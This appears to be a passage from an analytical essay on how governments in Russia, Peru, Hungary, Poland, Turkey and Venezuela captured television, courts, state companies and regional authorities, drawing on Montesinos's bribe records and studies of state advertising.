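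Many of NTV's journalists moved to TV6, a smaller channel in which Berezovsky owned 75 per cent. In September 2001 a shareholder with 15 per cent, the pension fund of the private oil company LUKoil, sued to close it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, the fund relied on a provision for liquidating loss-making companies. The provision expired on 1 January 2002, but ten days later Russia's highest commercial court upheld the liquidation. The foundation's *We Have Been Taken Off the Air* describes how the Press Ministry then cut off TV6's signal, telephones, internet and electricity, and how Lesin filled the channel with sport. A successor, TVS, lasted until 22 June 2003. The opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza recalls that Lesin switched it off "to protect the interests of viewers".

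### Gazprom, then oil

Gazprom had already taken over NTV when Putin put his own man in charge of the company. On 30 May 2001, hours after a meeting with Putin at the Kremlin, Gazprom's board voted unanimously to remove its chief executive, Rem Vyakhirev, whose contract was about to expire. His replacement, Alexei Miller, was a deputy energy minister who had worked with Putin in the St Petersburg city government. Lambroschini (2001) reports that the state then held 38 per cent of Gazprom's shares and five of the 11 seats on its board. The state was the largest shareholder but did not have a majority, and it had had little control over Gazprom since the company was created in 1992.

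The state's shareholding in Gazprom had given Yeltsin little influence, but it was now enough for Putin to replace the management. This was probably because Putin was willing to use prosecutors and the directors expected him to win. Vyakhirev was removed even though he had helped the Kremlin against NTV. His removal gave the Kremlin direct influence over a company that supplied up to a quarter of the state's revenue and about 8 per cent of the country's output.

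Oil took longer, because private companies produced about 90 per cent of it when Putin came to power. The largest private producer was Yukos, headed by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man. The Moscow Times' *How the State Got a Grip on Energy* lists several possible reasons for his arrest in October 2003. He was funding opposition candidates for parliament, planning his own pipeline to China and close to selling a quarter of Yukos to an American company. He had also publicly questioned Putin about a purchase by the state oil company, Rosneft. Tax claims against Yukos eventually reached $33 billion. In December 2004 an obscure company paid $9.4 billion at auction for Yukos's main production unit, which pumped 11 per cent of Russia's oil, and Rosneft bought that company within weeks. In 2005 Gazprom paid Abramovich $13 billion for another oil producer, Sibneft. By 2008 the state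 controlled around 42 per cent of oil production, up from 10 per cent.

The evidence of a political motive is weaker for Yukos than for NTV. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had denied the company a fair trial, but it did not find the hidden purpose that it had found in Gusinsky's case (*European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS*, 2011). It did not find one in *Case of Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013) either. The Court later awarded the shareholders 1.9 billion euros. Gusinsky's lawyers had produced a contract signed by a minister, whereas the political explanation for Yukos depends on the timing and on who gained.

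### The governors

Under an unspoken bargain with Yeltsin, the governors delivered votes when he needed them, and he let them run their regions as they wished. A 2008 Moscow Times article on what Russians call the "power vertical" describes how Putin ended this bargain. His decree of May 2000 grouped the regions into seven federal districts and put an envoy over each. Six of the seven envoys came from the security services or the armed forces, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists.

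In June the lower house, the Duma, passed a bill to remove governors from the Federation Council. The governors vetoed it, but the Duma overrode the veto, and by late July the governors had given in. They lost their immunity from prosecution and their votes on laws and senior appointments, including the appointment of the prosecutor general. Putin also gained the right to dismiss a governor under criminal investigation, even before prosecutors filed charges. That autumn a new tax code sent most regional tax revenue to Moscow, so governors could no longer withhold money in protest. Each change left them less able to resist the next, much as in Svolik's account of how rulers overcome their allies.

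Control over the regions also helped the Kremlin control the media. CPJ reports that the Press Ministry took over the subsidies on which many regional newspapers depended, and that local state media answered to the governors, more and more of whom were the Kremlin's candidates. Aleksandr Rutskoi, the governor of the Kursk region, lost his place on the ballot on the eve of the region's election in 2000, which many people saw as punishment for his criticism of Putin over the sinking of the submarine Kursk.

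Until 2004 voters still chose the governors. In September of that year gunmen seized a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus, and more than 300 people died. Putin said the country risked falling apart and announced an end to elections for governor. Under a December law, the president proposed a governor and the regional assembly confirmed the choice. A companion reform filled every seat in the Duma from party lists, which shut out independent members. Putin used the attack as the occasion for both changes, though neither had much to do with preventing another attack.

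The new system failed an early test in January 2005, when thousands of people protested against a law that replaced discounts on public services with small cash payments. A member of parliament quoted in The Moscow Times blamed the power vertical, because the Duma had passed the law in three months without serious debate. Putin blamed regional officials for miscalculating the payments and remained popular.

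Elections for governor returned in 2012, after large protests in Moscow, but with restrictions. Candidates needed signatures from local councillors, many of whom belonged to the ruling party, and from 2013 regions could instead have their assemblies choose the governor from the president's list. The president could still dismiss a governor and appoint an acting one, who then stood for election as the incumbent.

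### The "commanding heights"

In 2006 Putin told an American interviewer that Russia had more than 3,500 radio and television companies and over 40,000 print outlets, and that the Kremlin could not control them all even if it wanted to. Gehlbach thinks this was almost certainly true, but that Putin did not need to control them all. Unlike Soviet leaders, who had wanted to remake society, Putin wanted to stay in power, and for that he needed only the "commanding heights" of the media, above all the three national networks, by then called Rossiya, Channel One and NTV.

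Executives from the three networks met at the Kremlin every Friday to discuss the news of the past week and the week ahead. This was easy because so few people were involved. The networks kept "stop lists" of people who could never appear. During the 2008 presidential campaign, the average evening news programme gave Dmitry Medvedev, Putin's chosen successor, four minutes more than his three opponents combined.

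Outside the news, television executives could do almost anything that attracted viewers. On one entertainment show, a performer claimed to have planted the details of a murder in the audience's minds, and the audience answered "Knife", "Munich" and "Putin". The nervous host asked for someone to wipe "Putin" off the board, but it was written in permanent marker. Gehlbach cannot imagine such a scene with the name of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

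The networks needed this freedom because viewers could stop watching. NTV lost about three viewers in ten between 2000 and 2001, when its audience share fell from 17.9 to 12.6 per cent. Part of the loss may have had little to do with politics, since the departing journalists took the best programmes with them. After that, the networks relied on popular entertainment to attract viewers before the news. In surveys in both 2000 and 2007, about half of Russians thought they could extract something useful from television reports, but very few thought the news gave a full and objective picture. By 2006, more than a third did not remember the NTV affair.

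The Kremlin tolerated a good deal of criticism outside the most important media outlets. Gazprom gained control of the radio station Ekho Moskvy in July 2001 (PBS NewsHour, 2001), but the station's commentators went on attacking the government for years. Gehlbach suggests this was possible because the station's charter let its journalists veto the choice of chief editor, it made a profit, and officials, including Medvedev, who reportedly read its transcripts, may have found it a useful source of information.

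Ekho Moskvy's audience, mostly educated liberals in the big cities, probably mattered too. The Kremlin controlled national television, and *Freedom of Expression without Freedom of the Press*, an article in the *Journal of International Affairs*, calls the remaining independent media "irrelevant as tools of public accountability". This fits the argument about common knowledge better than Besley and Prat's basic model, in which a single free outlet is enough to inform voters.

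### Other explanations

Oil prices rose during Putin's years in power. By 2008 oil and gas provided two-thirds of the federal budget, and analysts told The Moscow Times that the power vertical seemed to work because the government had enough cash to cover its mistakes. But the Kremlin took NTV, ORT and the governors' seats within a year of Putin's inauguration, before most of the money arrived, so oil explains how he kept control better than how he gained it. Economic growth also strengthened some of the independent press. Print and radio advertising grew sixfold between 2000 and 2008, and Gehlbach and colleagues credit this growth with supporting new, serious business newspapers. Putin stayed popular when the economy fell into crisis at the end of the decade.

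Putin's popularity made each takeover easier. In a poll of September 2000 that CPJ cites, 38 per cent of Russians thought more state control of the media would be good for the country, and another 25 per cent thought it would make no difference. A few months later, journalists at Czech state television went on strike against a new director, and the government backed down after thousands of people protested daily in Prague. An NTV reporter predicted that this would not happen in Russia, and Zolotov counted only about 60 supporters outside the studios on the day of the shareholders' meeting. Later rallies were much larger, but Gazprom went ahead with the takeover. Public indifference clearly helped Putin, but it explains his later popularity less well, because friendly television had helped to elect him and then covered him favourably for years.

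A more serious rival explanation is that Putin's main source of power was his ability to prosecute, which he used to gain control of television, gas and the regions. Security officers took part in the search of Media-Most, and prosecutors acted against Gusinsky, Gazprom's directors, Berezovsky and Yukos. Governors also faced the threat of criminal investigation. The Russian case also weakens McMillan and Zoido's suggestion that control of the courts is worth nothing to a ruler who lacks television. In 2000 NTV was hostile to Putin, but he had cooperative prosecutors and used them to remove its owner. Still, he evidently thought fear alone would not be enough, since he spent so much effort on television.

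The weakness of Russian institutions in the 1990s helps explain why so few people defended them. Berezovsky and Gusinsky had used their channels to attack the government in 1997 after it sold shares in a telecommunications company to a rival. NTV got its frequency through Yeltsin's decrees and financed much of its growth with political loans. Some regions ignored federal law, and one allowed polygamy. Gennady Gudkov, a member of parliament who had belonged to Putin's party, told The Moscow Times that curbing the governors was useful, but that Putin then chose to strengthen only the executive when he could have strengthened the checks between the branches of government. The disorder of the 1990s therefore explains why people wanted a stronger state and why Putin could so easily take control of television, Gazprom and the governors, but it does not explain why he kept all of that control for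 himself.

Tina Burrett argues in *Television and Presidential Power in Putin's Russia* (2011) that public opinion had little influence on Russian policy between elections, and that television mattered more as the place where politicians, officials and businessmen fought one another. She believes Putin wanted control of it mainly to dominate them. As evidence, she points to the variety of coverage he allowed after the takeovers. NTV criticised the authorities over the Moscow theatre siege of 2002 and the arrest of Khodorkovsky in 2003, and before the parliamentary election of December 2003 it gave a liberal party more airtime than Putin's own. Burrett thinks this variety kept rival factions guessing about what the president wanted and let him settle their disputes. NTV lost its most outspoken journalists only after his re-election in 2004.

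Leaving NTV so free during an election campaign suggests that Putin's main aim was not to persuade voters, although the risk was small because NTV had only about an eighth of the audience after the takeover and Channel One was following the president's agenda closely. The heavy bias of 2008 looks more like an attempt to win votes. If Burrett is right about the early years, Putin gained more from driving out Gusinsky and Berezovsky than the number of viewers suggests, because every other owner could see what happened to those who opposed him.

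These causes all operated in Russia during the same eight years, so researchers cannot separate their effects by studying Russia alone. Nobody can say whether Putin would have lost an election with NTV still against him, or how much Gazprom's money added to the effect television already had. To find out, researchers need to compare countries whose leaders took control of some chokepoints but not others, or voters who could receive a channel with voters who could not. A single case can still disprove general claims, such as that a government needs a majority shareholding to take over a company's management. It can also show how a takeover worked, as Gusinsky's contract does in unusual detail.

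### Smaller media and the internet after 2012

Gehlbach warned in 2010 that controlling only the most important media outlets was a fragile strategy. Information still circulated through other outlets, and businessmen who had bought media companies to please Putin might change sides in a crisis. In December 2011, allegations of fraud in a parliamentary election led to the largest protests since the early 1990s. The organisers could not get onto national television, so they used the internet, which 43 per cent of Russians could reach by 2010, up from 2 per cent in 2000. The big networks stayed loyal and played down the protests, and Putin won the presidency again in March 2012.

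Putin then extended control to the outlets he had previously tolerated. Gehlbach and colleagues describe how 2012 laws made defamation a crime again and let officials block websites without a court order. In 2014 cable companies dropped Dozhd, a channel that had covered the protests, and the owner of the leading news site, Lenta.ru, dismissed its editor after official warnings. A new limit of 20 per cent on foreign ownership led Western publishers to sell the business daily *Vedomosti*. In 2019 the state gave itself central powers to block sites through the country's internet infrastructure, and in 2021 it labelled many remaining outlets "foreign agents", which frightened off advertisers.

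The state had less success with services it did not control. In 2018 it banned the messaging service Telegram for refusing to hand over encryption keys, but users could still access the service, and the state lifted the ban two years later.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the state closed most of the remaining independent media. Ekho Moskvy went off the air within days. Prosecutors later declared The Moscow Times an "undesirable" organisation, which made its work a crime.

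Gehlbach and colleagues conclude that the Kremlin came to see control of national television as no longer enough. The internet had made television less of a chokepoint, and by 2021 about 42 per cent of Russians got news from social media and 39 per cent from news sites. The Kremlin may have been more afraid than it needed to be when it began the crackdown, since its older methods of control had kept Putin in power through the protests of 2011 and 2012. For about a decade, control of a few institutions was enough, along with pliant prosecutors and a good deal of public support, because most Russians had no source of news other than television.

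## Peru, 1998 to 2000: what the secret police paid for each institution

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's secret police, ran much of the state for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He made the television owners, politicians and judges he bribed sign receipts. McMillan and Zoido used these records to compare what he paid for each check on the government, whereas nobody can say how much television, gas or the governors were each worth to Putin.

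Fujimori had no party of his own when he won the presidency in 1990. Inflation was above 7,000 per cent, and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, was at war with the state. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. In polls the next day, at least 71 per cent of respondents approved of closing Congress. The authorities captured the guerrillas' leader that year, the economy recovered, and Fujimori won again in 1995. The bribes that McMillan and Zoido studied date from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to secure Fujimori a third term, which the constitution appeared to forbid.

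### Why Montesinos kept records

No court would enforce a contract for a bribe, so Montesinos held people to their promises by filming them as they took the money in his office at the National Intelligence Service (SIN). He could threaten to release the tape of anyone who turned on him, though releasing it would expose him too. The tapes could also destroy President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely dismiss him. They also helped Montesinos keep track of whom he had paid and for what, in a network of more than 1,600 people.

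The number of tapes is uncertain. Congress holds more than 1,600, but the Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure* put the total at 2,400 or more. McMillan and Zoido used transcripts of 66 meetings, receipts they got from a journalist, reports by congressional commissions and the testimony of insiders, which they checked against other sources where they could. They also interviewed prosecutors and former officials. Many Peruvians believe Fujimori took several hundred tapes when he fled, so the surviving records may leave out some of the most important deals.

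### The prices

| Institution | Usual monthly payment | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Television | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest channels | More than $3 million |
| Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 for each politician | Under $300,000 |
| Courts | $5,000 to $10,000 for each senior judge | About $250,000 (estimate) |

Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, five times the total for the opposition politicians. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido write that Channel 5 got about the same as Channel 2, but they also list a $9 million contract for it. If that contract covered six months, like the other two channels' contracts, it was worth $1.5 million a month, and their total for television seems to add up only with the higher figure. In a recording described in *Camera Has Turned on Peru's TV Stations*, Channel 5's Ernesto Schutz asks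 for at least $12 million and Montesinos offers $9 million.

*The Politics of Illusion* (Calderón Bentin, 2018) puts the payments to Channel 4 higher still, at $22.7 million over 1999 and 2000. Smaller channels received less. Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, Cecilia Valenzuela and Luis Iberico, and the owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for help with his business and his court cases. The tabloid *El Tío* charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and made about $60,000 a month.

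Montesinos may never have paid all of these monthly amounts in the same month, because the contracts with Channels 2 and 4 ran from November 1999 to April 2000 and most of the politicians made their deals in April and May. But television alone cost more than the roughly $1.85 million a month he could draw from the SIN's secret budget and other government agencies. He raised the rest from state contracts, arms deals and other illegal business.

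The contract with Channel 2, which McMillan and Zoido reprint in translation, ended on 9 April 2000, the day of the presidential election. It referred to Montesinos only as "the Contractor" and required his approval for the headlines and content of every news programme. The channel could not interview a candidate or mention politics without his written consent, and he could veto any journalist. Each month the channel gave him a letter of credit for the sum he had paid, and he would burn the letter once the channel had met its obligations. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 per cent a day.

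### Seventeen politicians, but every channel

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid only 17 of the 69 opposition members, 12 to change sides and five to stay in their parties and inform on them. The Supreme Court decided cases by majority, so he needed three of its five judges. In the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. By 1997 the government had put 73 per cent of the judiciary on provisional terms, which allowed it to dismiss those judges.

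Montesinos needed every widely watched television channel, so each one could hold out for more money. This hold-up power is McMillan and Zoido's first explanation for the price gap. It fits well with his buying two more votes in Congress than he needed, so that no single legislator could do the same.

The bargaining with individual politicians fits less well, since they were so easy to replace that they should have been cheap. Montesinos complained on tape that he had offered one congressman five and had to pay twenty, apparently in thousands of dollars a month. Another member bargained for three weeks and got $50,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left people some profit so they would want to keep dealing with him.

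Their second explanation is that more was at stake with television, because it could make a scandal common knowledge. About 95 per cent of households in Lima had a television, while the best-selling serious newspaper, *El Comercio*, had about 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million. At a meeting with Montesinos in 1999, one general said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

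### Television and the courts together

In McMillan and Zoido's formula for the value of control, V(M, J), M stands for the media and J for the judges, and 1 means that the ruler controls them. The two are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more useful, if

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1).

McMillan and Zoido propose that control of the judges alone was worth nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of television alone was worth $60 million and control of both television and the judges was worth $100 million. The judges would then add $40 million for a ruler who already had television. Television would add $60 million for a ruler without the judges and $100 million for one who already had them.

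In Peru, control of judges and control of television sometimes worked together. Judges on the national elections board let Fujimori run for a third term. Honest judges who wanted to expose corrupt colleagues would have struggled to get a hearing on captured television, and could have expected the tabloids to slander them. But Montesinos also used judges to take over a hostile channel, which makes it harder to defend the claim that judges were worthless without television.

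The majority owner of that channel, Channel 2, was Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman with Peruvian nationality. In April 1997 its Sunday programme *Contrapunto* reported that the intelligence services had tortured one of their own agents, and a week later it reported on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that in January the prime minister had offered him the equivalent of $19 million to meet every Friday and decide which investigations to broadcast. He refused. After the April reports, army helicopters flew low over his mattress factory for months.

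On 13 July 1997 the official gazette announced that Ivcher was no longer Peruvian, and Peruvian law did not allow foreigners to own television channels. A judge gave control of the company to two minority shareholders, the brothers Samuel and Mendel Winter, and the police enforced the order on 19 September. The channel's news then supported the government. If V in McMillan and Zoido's formula measures the value of a lasting situation, and the judge mattered only because he gave the government control of a television channel, then the formula leaves out one of the main ways a ruler can use a court, to capture other institutions, as Putin's prosecutors did in Russia.

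After the government seized the channel, crowds demonstrated in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned Peru, and Fujimori withdrew the country from the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. Loyola Law School's *Ivcher Bronstein v. Peru* records that the Court still ruled against Peru in 2001. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the other owners could bargain because the government would not want to go through this again. But the sociologist Fernando Rospigliosi told the Court that the seizure had frightened the other owners, which should have lowered the payments they could demand. The best evidence for the owners' bargaining power may be that Montesinos still paid the Winters $500,000 a month, although they owed their control of the channel to him.

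### Channel N

The only television channel Montesinos did not bribe was Channel N, a cable news service that the owners of the newspaper *El Comercio* had launched in July 1999. Its fee was too high for most Peruvians, so it had only tens of thousands of subscribers, and he may have thought it harmless. On tape he dismissed *El Comercio* for printing only 80,000 copies and said he was worried about Channel 4, which reached 2 million people. He may also have known that the owners would refuse a bribe. The same family had controlled the newspaper since 1898, and its finances were sound.

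The channel still faced harassment. According to CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), the elections board fined it $84,000 because a guest quoted opinion polls on a live programme shortly before the election. IFEX, a network of press-freedom groups, reported that someone cut the channel's cable in May 2000 during a live broadcast of a speech by Fujimori.

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him giving $15,000 to Alberto Kouri, an opposition congressman who then joined Fujimori's party. The tape reached two other opposition congressmen, who played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. One of them, Luis Iberico, had directed *Contrapunto* until the police came to Channel 2, and Channel 9 had later accepted $50,000 to dismiss him.

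Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him. But Channel N broadcast the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then showed it too, probably because so many people had already seen the tape or heard about it that staying silent would have lost them viewers without protecting Montesinos.

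Two days after the press conference, Fujimori promised new elections in which he would not stand. Montesinos fled to Panama. By November the opposition controlled Congress, where Montesinos had bought a majority a few months earlier. Fujimori faxed his resignation from a hotel in Tokyo, but Congress rejected it and declared him morally unfit for office.

Even so, near-complete capture had worked for more than a year. Channel N had covered an opposition candidate's press conference that no other channel showed, and in February 2000 *El Comercio* reported that Fujimori's supporters had forged over a million signatures to register him as a candidate. He still got his third term, in an election that many considered rigged. This counts against Besley and Prat's assumption that one free outlet is enough. Channel N succeeded in September because viewers could judge its proof for themselves and because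 larger channels repeated it.

The government was also weaker by then. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 per cent a year since 1998, the election had set off large protests, and reporters had linked Montesinos to arms sales to Colombian guerrillas. Cecilia Valenzuela, the other journalist Channel 9 had been paid to dismiss, ran one of the news organisations investigating those sales. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to its end. But Calderón Bentin reports that 53 per cent of Peruvians still approved of Fujimori just before the tape appeared, so his fall was far from certain without it.

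Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, stayed in office after a similar leak the same year. An opposition politician released recordings in which Kuchma appeared to order the harassment of opponents and the manipulation of votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma controlled the newspapers and television. McMillan and Zoido think video helped bring down the government in Peru because seeing a bribe is more convincing than reading about one.

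### Can a bribe measure importance?

McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. Their figure for judges is partly a guess. The receipts add up to about $100,000 a month if the payments were monthly, and McMillan and Zoido assumed another $150,000 for 26 judges whose bribes they could not find. But the difference is too large for missing data to explain, because the bribes to judges would have to be 12 times their estimate to match those paid to television.

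A stronger objection is that television owners were richer than judges, so they may have required larger bribes. McMillan and Zoido answer that the channels were deep in debt, which made their owners more willing to accept bribes. This only partly meets the objection, because Channels 2 and 4 together owed one bank about $13 million, and only a large bribe would help with that much debt. A better answer is that the newspaper *El Tío*, which was also owned by a businessman, received a twenty-fifth of what Channel 4 did. This suggests that Montesinos was also paying for the size of the audience.

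The hold-up explanation makes the size of a bribe weaker evidence of an institution's importance. If television was expensive because Montesinos could not replace any of the channels, its price reflects the owners' bargaining power as well as its importance. A majority in Congress may have been worth just as much to him and cost less because he had 69 possible sellers. A bribe shows only that the buyer expected at least that much value in return.

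Montesinos could also control some institutions without paying much cash. He decided military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top posts, 13 of them his former classmates. A low payment therefore doesn't show that an institution mattered little. For example, McMillan and Zoido list receipts totalling $11,000 from two judges involved in the Ivcher case, in which the government took a television channel whose owner had turned down $19 million.

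The prices reflect Montesinos's judgment of what each institution was worth, and he could be mistaken. He paid millions to the channels with the largest audiences but nothing to the one that first broadcast the tape.

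## Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela compared, and cross-national data

Putin and Fujimori governed countries where democracy was weak. Hungary and Poland were members of the European Union when their elected governments captured institutions, mostly without jailing anyone. Voters later removed both governments. The leaders of Turkey and Venezuela also used mass dismissals, closures and arrests. The table lists the main institutions in roughly the order each government gained control of them.

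| Country | Institutions captured | Legal means | What stayed largely free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary under Viktor Orbán, 2010–2026 | Media regulator and public broadcaster; high courts; private media | New laws and a new constitution; state advertising; purchases by allies | The largest commercial channel, RTL; several news sites |
| Poland under Law and Justice, 2015–2023 | Constitutional court; public broadcasters; other courts; regional newspapers | Ordinary laws; appointments; purchase by a state-controlled company | The television network TVN; city governments |
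| Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, from 2003 | Private media groups, one by one; high courts; Kurdish-run municipalities | Tax fines and sales; a referendum; an emergency decree | Mayors of the big western cities, until 2025; a few small channels |
| Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, 1999–2013 | Congress and courts; the oil company PDVSA; the channel RCTV | A constituent assembly; dismissals; refusal to renew a licence | Many newspapers; the news channel Globovisión |

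### Advertising as payment in Hungary

Orbán's government paid for friendly coverage largely through advertising. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares where Hungary's state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, and its private companies advertised between 1994 and 2016. Private companies advertise to reach customers, so a large gap between the two suggests that the state companies had another motive.

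Until 2015 most of the media friendly to Orbán belonged to Lajos Simicska, his former college roommate. When the left governed, state companies split their advertising between Simicska's daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and the main left-wing daily, *Népszabadság*, much as private firms did. When the right governed, they shifted 37 percentage points more of it to *Magyar Nemzet*. In 2011 a partner of Simicska bought *Metropol*, a free newspaper distributed in subway stations, and its share of state companies' newspaper advertising rose from 20 to 50 per cent in a month, while private firms hardly reacted. *Metropol*'s readers can't have changed that quickly, so a wish to reach conservative readers doesn't explain the increase. Shared values don't explain the pattern either, because state companies also moved their billboard advertising to Simicska's billboards, which have no editorial line.

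In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out in public. Within months the share of state companies' newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies dropped from above 60 per cent to below 20 per cent. One of them, *Magyar Nemzet*, then wrote more about government corruption. The share of its articles that covered a scandal rose by 1.25 percentage points compared with a smaller pro-government daily, where about 1.3 per cent of articles did.

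The reverse happened at Origo, one of the two leading news sites, after a business group connected to the central bank governor's cousin bought it in 2016. State companies advertised there much more, and its coverage of scandals fell by 1.65 points compared with its main rival, Index. Origo is the clearer case, because the missing advertisements may not be the only reason Simicska's newspaper changed. He also had a personal grudge, and several of his leading journalists had just resigned.

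Szeidl and Szucs estimate that the government spent about $1.90 to give a friendly outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. This ratio is τ in Besley and Prat's model. At that rate, capturing the five television channels in the earlier example would cost $114 million, more than the $100 million the office is worth. But Orbán did not have to buy every outlet. RTL and several popular news sites stayed independent and reported on corruption, and he still won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022, so Besley and Prat's assumption that one free outlet is enough to defeat capture fails here too.

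### The KESMA foundation

The Hungarian government also used its media regulator to decide who could own media outlets. According to 444's *The Art of Media War* (2022), the regulator blocked a merger between two foreign publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier, until they agreed to sell important titles to buyers close to the government. The Austrian businessman who bought them also acquired *Népszabadság*, which closed suddenly in 2016.

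In November 2018 the owners of most pro-government outlets in Hungary gave them to a foundation known as KESMA. Within hours it became the largest media company in the country, according to IPI's *One Hungarian media monster to rule them all*. Its holdings included every county newspaper, and The Orange Files' *The Central European Press and Media Foundation* puts the total at 476 outlets. Such a merger would normally need approval from the competition authority, GVH. On 5 December the government exempted it from competition law by declaring it to be of "national strategic importance", and the authority closed its examination the next day (GVH 2018).

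After the quarrel with Simicska, Orbán's allies had divided the friendly media among several owners with no business ties to one another. KESMA brought most of the outlets back together, this time under a foundation with no owner. Part of the attraction was probably that there would be no owner to quarrel with the prime minister over money, as Simicska had, or hold out for a higher price.

Mertek, a Hungarian media monitor, estimated how much of the news market the government's side controlled in *Fidesz friendly media dominate everywhere* (2019). KESMA had about 39 per cent of revenue. Adding other owners allied with Orbán's party, Fidesz, raised the share to 64 per cent, and adding the public broadcaster raised it to 77.8 per cent. The last figure measures money, but many writers have since repeated it as if it measured what Hungarians watched and read. It counts the public broadcaster's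 whole budget, including entertainment, but leaves out newspapers owned by local councils and the news bulletins that the broadcaster supplied to many independent radio stations.

### Two oil companies

Law and Justice never had the two-thirds majority that allowed Orbán to rewrite Hungary's constitution, and foreign companies owned much of Poland's private press. In December 2020 Orlen, an oil company in which the state held a stake of about 27 per cent, agreed to buy the newspaper group Polska Press from a German publisher. The group owned 20 of Poland's 24 regional dailies and about 120 local weeklies. Orlen said it wanted to reach the papers' online readers as customers.

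The competition authority approved the purchase in February 2021. Poland's ombudsman, an official who defends citizens' rights, challenged the decision, and a court suspended it in April. Orlen replaced the group's managers anyway, and most of the chief editors left over the following months. The government needed only a minority of Orlen's shares to direct it, as at Gazprom.

The party failed to change the ownership of a larger outlet, TVN, the main independent television network. In 2021 parliament passed a law that would have forced TVN's American owner to give up its majority stake, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, vetoed it after street protests and objections from the US government.

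Chávez took control of PDVSA, Venezuela's state-owned oil company, mainly for its money. Its managers had run it with little government interference. In December 2002 many of them joined a general strike meant to force him from office. The strike collapsed after about two months, and he dismissed some 18,000 employees, close to half of the workforce. The government then spent PDVSA's revenue on popular social programmes, much of it outside the ordinary budget. In 2006 the oil minister told staff that anyone who did not support Chávez should leave. The dismissals stripped PDVSA of much of its expertise, which probably contributed to the long decline in its production.

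The owners of RCTV, one of Venezuela's most popular channels, had supported a coup that briefly removed Chávez in April 2002. When the channel's licence expired in May 2007, the government refused to renew it and gave the frequency to a new state channel. Venevisión, a rival that had also opposed Chávez but since softened its coverage, kept its licence. The closure set off large student protests and appears to have reduced Chávez's vote in places that lost the channel.

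### Owners and mayors in Turkey

Turkey's government pressured media owners through their other businesses. In 2009 the tax authorities fined the Doğan group, then the country's largest media company, about $2.5 billion after its newspapers reported on a charity fraud linked to people close to the ruling party. Doğan sold two newspapers in 2011. In March 2018, three months before national elections, it agreed to sell the rest of its main outlets, including the daily *Hürriyet* and the channel CNN Türk, to the pro-government Demirören group for around $900 million. A state-owned bank reportedly lent the buyer much of the money.

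Erdoğan kept elections for mayor but overrode some of the results, whereas Putin stopped holding elections for regional governors. In September 2016, a few weeks after a failed coup, an emergency decree let the government appoint a trustee to run a municipality when it suspended the mayor over alleged links to terrorism. Until then, the municipal council had elected the replacement. Trustees took over more than 90 of the 102 municipalities that the main Kurdish party had won in 2014, and the government replaced most of the party's mayors again after the 2019 local elections.

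Istanbul and Ankara also elected opposition mayors in 2019, and no trustee took over either city. In March 2025 police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, who was Erdoğan's strongest rival for the presidency. Even then the city council, where the opposition had a majority, chose an acting mayor from İmamoğlu's party.

### Defeats in Poland and Hungary

Law and Justice came first in Poland's October 2023 election, with 35 per cent of the vote, but three opposition alliances together won 248 of the 460 seats. Public television had supported the government throughout the campaign, but TVN, which had a similar reach, had not.

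Orbán had captured much more, so his defeat is harder to explain by what he had left free. On 12 April 2026 Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, won 53.18 per cent of the vote against 38.61 per cent for Fidesz and its ally, according to CGTN (2026). Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reports that this gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats and that Orbán quickly conceded.

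The captured outlets had backed the government right up to the election. VideoAge International's *Media Evolution in Hungary* (2026) reports that M1, the main state channel, had given Tisza's candidates no airtime. Observers from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, found that voters had a genuine choice but that the parties did not compete on equal terms. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* reports that international observers also criticised biased media, the use of state resources in the campaign and the lack of televised debates.

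Gizińska (2026), in *Elections in Hungary*, points out that the electoral system Fidesz redesigned in 2011 rewards the winning party. In 2014 it turned 45 per cent of the vote into two-thirds of the seats for Fidesz. In 2026 it helped Fidesz's opponent, Tisza, turning 53 per cent of the vote into 71 per cent of the seats, enough to change the constitution.

### What happened to the captured outlets

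Outlets that had depended on state advertising collapsed within months. In June 2026 Mediaworks, KESMA's main publisher, announced layoffs and attributed them to changes in what people read (Czinkóczi, 2026, *Hivatalosan is bejelentette a leépítéseket a Mediaworks*). Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026) reports that *Magyar Nemzet* dismissed half its staff and planned to become a weekly, and that the news site Pesti Srácok dismissed all of its staff. TV2, the second-largest commercial channel, dismissed its pro-Orbán news director.

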